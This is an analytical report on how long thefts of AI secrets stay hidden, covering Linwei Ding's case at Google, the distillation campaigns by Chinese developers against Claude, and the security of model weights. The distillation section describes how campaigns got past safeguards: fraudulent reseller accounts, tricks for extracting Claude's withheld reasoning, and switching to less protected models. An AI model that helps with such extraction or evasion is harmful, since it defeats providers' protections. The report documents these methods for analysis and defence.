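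Prosecutors' estimates of how much Ding took grew during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files and charged him over four groups of secrets. Eleven months later, a new indictment raised this to more than 1,000 files and seven categories. By the trial, the total was more than 14,000 pages, of which 2,425 allegedly contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China's coverage of the proceedings. The usual figure of "more than 2,000 pages" covers about a sixth of what he uploaded. The start date was the same in both indictments, so first reports of a theft seem to be a better guide to when it happened than to how much was taken.

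#### How Google noticed

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those instead of the original files. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. The software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, too many to check by hand.

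Google first caught Ding uploading files in December 2023, but it missed the main theft. On 2 December, he sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Security staff noticed 66 files, some containing information about Google employees, and wondered whether he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

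Ding was running a start-up called Zhisuan in China. He had given his office badge to an intern, who scanned it on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if Ding was at work in California. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

On about 29 December, the date given in both indictments, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Google cut off his network access about an hour later, searched the record of his activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

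That is the right date for detection. The interview on 8 December is a possible alternative, since Google knew by then that Ding had copied something, but Google did not yet know about the thefts that later led to the charges. The choice changes the dwell time by only three weeks.

Google's logs had held the evidence for 19 months, and investigators found it within hours or days once they had a reason to look at one employee. Many BRICKSTORM victims, by contrast, had deleted the logs they needed. Because Google kept its logs for so long, the case has an exact start date, but the logs did little to help catch Ding sooner.

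MiraclePlus, the start-up investor that organised the Beijing conference, had published a summary in Chinese the day after the event. It described Ding as one of ten people in the world able to build a computing platform with 10,000 AI chips, and mentioned the one he had worked on at Google. This clue was public about a month before Google acted, but it did not reveal that Ding still worked there or had copied any files, so a forecaster would have seen only an engineer promoting his past work.

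Google nearly noticed too late. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his house on 6 January. If the tip had come ten days later, he would probably have been in China, where American authorities could not have arrested him.

#### The prosecution

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* records that the FBI arrested Ding on 6 March 2024 and that prosecutors unsealed the indictment the same day. Measured from the first upload, the dwell time was just over 19 months, the disclosure lag 68 days and the concealment time about 21 and a half months. The lag was almost the same as F5's 67 days, although Google's was due to a criminal investigation and F5's to a regulatory filing.

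After an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts in that verdict for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven counts of trade-secret theft. The ruling does not change the dates of the theft, but a list of espionage cases compiled from the January headlines would wrongly record an espionage conviction for Ding.

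On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Taiwan's courts gave Chen Li-ming ten years for photographing TSMC's files.

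Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing its loss on the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. The "or" leaves open whether the company gained anything useful from the theft. China's commerce ministry denied that stolen secrets had contributed to the country's progress in AI.

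#### Whether anyone used the files

Nobody is publicly known to have built anything with Google's documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them to his personal account, according to The Wire China. But he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, so he apparently meant to keep them. Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

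The best evidence that Ding got some use from the documents is the timing of his uploads. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding would upload more Google material when potential investors wanted more technical detail. He also told investors he could copy and improve Google's platform. But one of the venture capital firms that turned him down complained that his pitch left many technical points uncovered, which would be odd if he had been sharing the designs freely.

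Ding could also have passed on a lot without sending a file. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that had offered him a job as chief technology officer, asked him to tell its software team about Google's internal library. Ding replied that it would be better to do so when he got back, and that the documents were confidential but knowledge was not once a person had left the job. The trial produced no public record of what he told colleagues in China over the following year, and no log would contain it. The lack of evidence of use is therefore fairly strong evidence that the PDFs went unused, but only weak evidence that he didn't share what he knew.

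Prosecutors argued that the documents allowed Ding to "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue. Both could be partly right, because a design document can help an experienced team avoid some mistakes even if it isn't a complete set of instructions.

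Zhisuan could not have tested the question. It had two full-time employees besides Ding and one part-time employee, and Google locked him out about two months after he incorporated it. An earlier pitch under the same name had sought $5 million to $8 million. At roughly $10,000 a chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would have cost about $100 million, so the company would have needed customers who already owned the hardware. This is another case of limited absorptive capacity, and it suggests that the theft had almost no effect on the American lead. The effect could have been much larger if a large Chinese cloud company had obtained the same files.

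Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers also argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors maintained that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work. A conviction requires that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the jury evidently accepted that Google had, but this is a fairly low standard. If even a tenth of those 160,000 people could read these files, 16,000 people could leak them, which is 16 times the roughly 1,000 employees who, on Dean's estimate, could reproduce a leading company's key secrets from memory.

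### Why the delays fell in different places

| Case | Theft began | Victim noticed | Public learned | Dwell time | Disclosure lag | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | early 2023 | by April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | at most about 4 months | at least 14 months | about 15 to 18 months |
| Google | 21 May 2022 | about 29 December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | 19 months | 2 months | 21½ months |

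At Google, about 90% of the delay between the theft and its public disclosure came before detection, while at OpenAI at least three-quarters came after it. Better monitoring could have exposed Ding a year earlier, but it would hardly have changed when the public heard about OpenAI's hacker. A legal duty to report stolen research would have made the OpenAI breach public sooner, but it would have made little difference at Google.

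The companies also had different incentives once they discovered the breaches, much as TSMC and NXP did. Google had identified a suspect in California who was about to leave the country with its documents, and only the police could stop him. Involving the police meant prosecutors would decide when the public found out, and the Justice Department wanted publicity for the case. OpenAI was dealing with an outsider and had nothing obvious to recover.

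Google's openness in March 2024 may not be typical of how it handles leaks. On 8 December 2023, after Ding had sent 66 internal files to his own account, the company accepted a signed promise from him and closed the case. Without the tip from Beijing, the matter might well have ended there, and nobody outside Google would have heard of it. Large companies presumably close many such cases, most of them harmless, but some may resemble Ding's.

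### Insider suits between AI companies

Some insider cases become public within weeks, usually because an employee has left for a competitor that the old employer can sue. On 28 August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. Its complaint alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his personal storage on 25 July, after selling about $7 million of xAI stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted taking files at a meeting with the company on 14 August.

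According to xAI, the dwell time was less than three weeks, the disclosure lag was about two weeks, and the whole concealment time was 34 days. Ding's theft stayed hidden about nineteen times as long. The xAI figures come from its complaint, which contains only one side's allegations. A judge soon temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor. Courts grant such orders to prevent possible harm while a case is pending, and this one did not settle whether Li had stolen anything or whether OpenAI had received it.

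In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that the company had hired Li and other xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to revise it. A list of AI thefts that counted every lawsuit would include this one as a theft by OpenAI, even though the court found the allegations insufficient for the case to proceed.

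The speed comes mainly from the purpose of the suit. A company that wants a court to stop a former employee from starting work at a competitor has to sue within days or weeks and describe the alleged theft in a public filing. It also needs a defendant within the court's reach. An engineer who moves between Californian companies meets these conditions, but one who flies home to a start-up in Beijing usually doesn't.

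A forecaster can therefore learn little from these suits about how quickly theft on behalf of a Chinese developer would surface. Any secrets that were taken also moved from one American company to another, which leaves the American lead over China roughly unchanged.

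## Extraction of AI models through their public interfaces

Chinese AI developers have also sent American models millions of requests, much as ordinary customers do, and trained their own models on the answers. They did this without breaking into a network or recruiting an insider. The earliest known campaign dates from late 2024. The first public accusation followed within about four months, the first company figures after 14 to 17 months, and a government account naming the companies after 20 to 23 months.

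### How a campaign works

A developer that wants to distil a competitor's stronger model collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, has that model solve them, and trains its own model to produce similar solutions. The answers are more useful for training if they include the reasoning the model writes out before its final reply. American developers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and the people behind the recent campaigns put a lot of effort into recovering it.

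Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers reach them through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the network opens another.

Requests for a careful data analysis look suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-copies, all aimed at the same skill, even though any one of them would look innocent alone. When Anthropic finds such a cluster, it tries to link the accounts to a company through IP addresses and request metadata. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models.

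Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider has a record of what its model returned. Many BRICKSTORM victims could not work out what the intruders had copied, whereas Anthropic could count the exchanges. Anthropic also observed one campaign, by the Shanghai developer MiniMax, while it was under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

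A provider's logs can miss extraction, though, because some resellers save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them to developers. The logs would show only the customers' ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts.

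### The accusations, from January 2025 to September 2026

Microsoft noticed the suspected DeepSeek campaign in the autumn of 2024 and told OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025). David Sacks made the accusation publicly on 28 January 2025 but did not describe his evidence. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have distilled its models.

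Over the next year the accusations continued, but without figures. In June 2025, outside experts alleged that DeepSeek had trained an updated R1 partly on Google's Gemini, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). OpenAI repeated its charge in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways to punish those responsible. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese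 Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, dated the activity to "at least late 2024", and listed the American models that several of the firms had used. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them.

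Two days later Anthropic reported on seven laboratories, with much larger numbers than in February.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February 2026 report | Exchanges with Claude, September 2026 report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
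| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. DeepSeek's count for a single fortnight in July was 80 times the total Anthropic attributed to it in the February report. Some of the increase is presumably real growth. But Anthropic may also have become better at linking traffic to companies, and the February report gave no dates for its counts, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the two reports.

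The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned. Over ten days in June, Z.ai used most of its roughly three million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it was also using a better model to serve its customers.

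Five companies are on both the government's list and Anthropic's. StepFun is only on the government's, and Xiaomi and SenseTime are only on Anthropic's. The agencies say that Alibaba was distilling Claude in late 2025, but Anthropic did not name Alibaba in its February report. Anthropic either had not yet noticed or was not yet sure enough to say so. Even a provider that can inspect all the traffic to its own models may need months to work out who is behind it.

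The advisory's dates don't match its list of models. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state or the list is wrong.

### The replies from China

The companies have said very little. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund where it began, did not immediately respond to Bloomberg in January 2025. None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment in September 2026, according to The Next Web. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

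The Chinese government has denied the charge. After the April memo, its embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the claims groundless, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. An embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of these replies addressed particular accounts, dates or models.

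Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing. But it leaves a public record that comes almost entirely from the accusers, who have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that others wrongly cite progress due to distillation as proof that the limits have failed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after the April memo, noted that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. The advisory comes from three agencies with their own sources, but some of what they know may have come from the same companies, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

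Some evidence comes from outside the providers' logs. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes an experiment in which a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the instructions that tell Chinese models who made them, then asked the models who they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. These answers are consistent with distillation, though a model could also learn them from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted online. The experiment cannot show how much material a company collected.

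The evidence that large-scale distillation happened is strong, but the evidence that it forms the core of these companies' development is much weaker. The agencies infer the latter from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone doesn't establish it, since some of the traffic had other purposes. A later section discusses how much of the gap with American models distillation closed.

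### Three ways to measure the lag

The agencies' "late 2024" could mean any time from October to December, so each lag below is a range of about three months.

| Event that made the campaign public | Date | Time since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First accusation, against DeepSeek | 28 January 2025 | 1 to 4 months |
| First company figures, from Anthropic | 23 February 2026 | 14 to 17 months |
| White House memo | 23 April 2026 | 16 to 19 months |
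| Advisory naming six companies | 8 September 2026 | 20 to 23 months |

All of these are minimums. The agencies date the start to late 2024, the same season in which Microsoft noticed the traffic, so that date may only reflect when somebody first looked. Earlier and smaller campaigns could have gone unnoticed, and the uncertain starting date makes the dwell time uncertain too.

The concealment time, measured to the first accusation, is one of the shortest of any case so far. But a forecaster in February 2025 had only an official's assertion and a company's suspicion, which is too little to estimate an effect. Numbers became available only a year later, and they concerned Claude, whereas the original accusation concerned OpenAI's models.

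Measured to the advisory, the campaign took about as long to surface as Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which became public after 21 and a half months. This comparison makes distillation look slower to surface than the headline figure does, but it isn't quite fair. The public first heard of Ding's case through his indictment, whereas newspapers had been writing about distillation for 19 months by September 2026.

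The lag also varies among the companies. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, and Anthropic named the company in February 2026, about eight months later. StepFun's campaign began in late 2025, and the advisory named the company eight to eleven months after that. DeepSeek's case probably came out fastest because R1 had caused a sharp fall in stock prices the day before Sacks spoke, and many people wanted to know how a little-known company had built it. A company whose models attract less attention can expect a longer delay before it is named.

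### Why this channel is so visible

Distillation, which copies a model's skills through its answers, takes thousands or millions of requests, and each one leaves an entry in somebody's log. An engineer, by contrast, can carry a month's most important secrets out of a laboratory in his head.

Several providers also see parts of the same campaign. Anthropic confirmed some of its February attributions with industry partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though their lawyers are still cautious about how much they can share because of antitrust law. The use of resellers also helps investigators. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one investigation could expose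 three companies, much as a break-in at an airline exposed the hackers at NXP.

Victims of distillation also have less reason to keep quiet than victims of hacking. A hacked company has to admit that its defences failed, while a company whose models were distilled can complain that foreign competitors abused a service it sells, which implies that its models are worth copying. OpenAI, for example, told neither the public nor the FBI about the hacker who got into its internal forum in 2023, but it discussed DeepSeek openly within days of the first press report.

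### How the visibility can mislead

A forecaster who counts publicly known cases will find far more distillation than anything else. Suppose that in one year Chinese developers ran 20 distillation campaigns against American laboratories, obtained secrets from 20 employees and hacked into 20 internal systems. If the public knew of 18 of the campaigns, four of the employees and one of the hacks two years later, distillation would make up 78% of the known cases but only a third of all cases. The true proportions in AI are unknown, but distillation is almost certainly detected at a higher rate than theft through employees or hacking.

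Other thefts may not surface as quickly. The public learned within four months that DeepSeek was suspected of distillation, but it could still be unaware of a stolen training method, because an employee who describes the method over dinner leaves no log for Microsoft's researchers to notice.

When a Chinese model turns out to be surprisingly good, a forecaster who knows about the 151 million exchanges may credit distillation and look no further. The developer's own research could explain the model's quality equally well, and so could an undiscovered theft. Distillers can copy only models they can reach, which provides a partial check. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. If a Chinese model matched an unreleased American one in some unusual respect, distillation of public models would be a poor explanation.

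Visible distillation traffic may eventually fall even if theft overall does not. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning and can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. When its safeguards frustrated Z.ai's attempts to collect hacking skills from its Fable model, Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought these had weaker protections. If every provider tightened its defences, some developers might give up, while others might turn to hacking or recruitment, which are harder to detect. Reported distillation would fall in both cases, so the decline alone would not reveal which had happened.

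### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

FDD, a Washington think tank, describes distillation as theft. The word also appears in the title of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation", which it defines as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to distinguish the practice from authorised distillation, such as a company making a smaller version of its own model.

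The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) thought intellectual property claims against DeepSeek looked unpromising, because OpenAI was unlikely to hold patents covering a model's outputs and had not given specific evidence that DeepSeek had reached its secret data. Breach of contract claims looked better, because OpenAI's customers agree to its terms of use. Anthropic's February announcement also relied on its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation that the companies had "violated corporate law", which goes further than what Anthropic wrote.

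People who call extraction ordinary practice point out that every large developer distils its own models. Critics add that American companies built those models from other people's work. 404 Media made this point in a January 2025 article mocking OpenAI for complaining that DeepSeek had taken data OpenAI had itself taken from others. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek broke its agreement with OpenAI. American companies also build on Chinese models. O'Brien mentions that the maker of the coding tool Cursor based a product on one of Moonshot's. But Moonshot had released that model for others to use, so Cursor's maker did not need false accounts to get it.

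The methods matter more than whether they are called "distillation." According to Anthropic, resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used other companies' login keys, which is fraud whatever the legal status of a model's answers. Some campaigns also extracted reasoning that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text, so that a later request can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to convert them back into the full reasoning. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

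A compromise, as defined earlier, involves confidential material. The hidden reasoning meets that definition, but answers that any customer could have received probably don't. Distillation campaigns are best recorded separately from other AI thefts, because mixing them in would add several cases with short concealment times and make theft from AI companies look much easier to detect than it is.

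## Model weights: no publicly confirmed theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading company's private AI model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks that more than 100 experts advised on, reported "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have emerged in the following year. When other outlets covered a Financial Times article of 4 December 2026 on the laboratories' weak security, they described theft as something that could happen.

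Weights have leaked, though. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed it within days. In both cases the company had already given copies to outsiders, and the public found out quickly because the leakers published the files, which a competitor that stole weights to get ahead would not do.

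Some disclosures are too vague to show whether weights were stolen. In October 2026 hackers twice broke into Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the second breach they took "datasets and other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). That phrase could include customers' versions of models, or only records of how customers used the models. Fireworks mostly runs models that anyone can download, so even stolen weights would have had little effect on the American lead in AI.

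### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, defines a scale of security levels. A company reaches a level when it can probably stop the kind of attacker described at that level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
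| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states' hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at SL3 should therefore expect to lose its weights if a leading state makes an ordinary effort to steal them. Such an effort would cost up to $10 million, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

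The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters article that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. The Financial Times also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

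The accounts don't name the assessors or make clear whether both companies fall short by the same amount. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) is another version of the same story, so it adds no independent support.

Anthropic's rating has better support because, according to Mehta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make itself look weaker than it was. The admission about insiders also fits a rating just below SL3, because a company at SL3 is supposed to be able to stop them. OpenAI's rating rests on the two anonymous sources and Rosen.

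Other developers may be less secure. Bengio and colleagues write that some have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A state that wanted a strong model could steal from the least protected company that had one.

Neither company is likely to reach SL4 soon. Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. These measures could slow research. Bengio and colleagues expect that some improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and proposes special hardware to hold the weights.

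The same agenda warns that a theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That seems too high for China at present, because a theft cannot erase a larger lead than exists, and leading Chinese models are about seven months behind released American ones. The gap with unreleased models is larger, but probably by months rather than years. "Years" would better describe the gain for a country with no strong AI developer of its own.

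### What former officials told Congress

At an open House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies.

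McMaster's point matters for how long a theft stays hidden as well as for how likely it is. At NXP, and apparently in the TSMC case involving a deputy manager, investigators exposed the theft while looking into something else. If few investigators are looking for Chinese spies, such chance discoveries happen less often. Defense One also noted that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI but, unlike with quantum technology, had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it.

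In Defense One's account, none of the former officials described stolen weights. The opening statements reproduced in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) don't mention AI companies as targets. We can infer little from either omission, because witnesses at an open hearing could not discuss a classified case, and officials who have left government may not know of recent ones.

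David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave the same committee a more alarming picture in later testimony, published as *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He imagined a war over Taiwan in which China's weapons include a model stolen from an American laboratory, and said that "we have already seen pieces of each" scenario. His examples from the laboratories were Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the distillation campaigns. Neither involved weights, so his remark does not necessarily mean that somebody had already stolen a model.

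### Two explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation is that nobody has managed to steal the weights of a leading private model. Weights are much easier to guard than ideas, because few employees need to copy the whole file and a company can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold it. Photographing a screen or writing notes by hand, which worked at TSMC and Samsung, is not a practical way to copy two terabytes of numbers.

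The size of the file also forces a thief to choose between speed and stealth. Copying two terabytes in two weeks means moving about 140 gigabytes a day, which a company that watches its outgoing traffic should notice. Over 393 days, the average stay of a BRICKSTORM intruder, the same theft needs only about 5 gigabytes a day, which is much easier to hide. But by then the model is 13 months old, and Chinese developers would probably have matched it without the theft several months earlier, so a slow copy is more useful to a country that is further behind.

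The distillation campaigns also suggest that the Chinese companies behind them did not have the weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot worked hard to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. With a copy of Claude, they could have produced the answers and the reasoning on their own computers, without false accounts. This is decent evidence about the companies but weaker evidence about the Chinese state, since an intelligence agency might not share what it had stolen. Chips are also scarce in China, so even a company with stolen weights might have found it convenient to keep sending some requests to Claude, which run on Anthropic's chips.

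The other explanation is that a theft has happened and the victim either hasn't noticed or has kept quiet. RAND's levels describe whether a company can stop an attacker, and a group skilled enough to get past SL3 defences is probably also good at hiding. Even the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated had often gone unnoticed for months. Private companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about hackers' methods, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a laboratory may not know what to look for. Feith recommended permanent channels for sharing such intelligence.

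A laboratory might also miss a theft of weights from a partner's servers, because the thief might never touch the network that the laboratory watches most closely. A laboratory's models run in data centres that other companies may own, and contractors and cloud providers have access to parts of its systems. In the second Fireworks breach, the hackers came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines.

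If a laboratory did notice a theft, it might not tell anyone. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about its 2023 breach, and a company that had lost its best model would have more reason to conceal it. The American government might stay quiet too, as it did about many of the Soviet spies it identified through the Venona decryptions.

For the period through 2025, the first explanation seems more likely. Copying weights means transferring a lot of data, the companies most likely to use stolen weights behaved as if they didn't have them, and a stolen model would have gone out of date within months. We can infer very little from this evidence about whether methods were stolen, and they may have leaked many times in that period.

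The case that nobody has stolen weights is weaker for 2026. In early December the National Security Agency said that leading AI companies' discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. A state that wants to read other countries' messages, or protect its own, now has a strong reason to steal an unreleased model even if its own companies would catch up within a year. The New York Times reported in the same week that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into the computers of several American agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is right, the hackers got into agencies that probably guard their secrets better than AI companies do.

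A theft in the autumn of 2026 would also have had only weeks to become known. The next section covers how much an observer can infer from seeing no cases.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI manager, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the future of AI. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

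The forecast was mainly about algorithmic insights. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much, though he expected weights to matter enormously within a few years. In his view, methods already mattered because laboratories were inventing the techniques that would lead to AGI. He said that secrets were leaking at parties in San Francisco and that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, when perhaps only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough.

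The 24 months ended in June 2026, and public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. Ding's theft and the OpenAI breach both happened before he wrote. Distillation took place during the period, but it copies a model's skills and reveals only a little about how the developer trained it. An engineer could have described a new training method to a Chinese competitor in 2025 without leaving any sign in the public record.

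If a leak in June 2026 stayed hidden for as long as Ding's theft, it would come out in the spring of 2028. If it stayed hidden for as long as the theft from NXP, it would come out in 2032. Evidence may therefore confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast some day, but a continued lack of evidence can't rule it out by any particular date. The forecast does become less likely with each year in which nothing surfaces, though for leaks by word of mouth this should happen only slowly.

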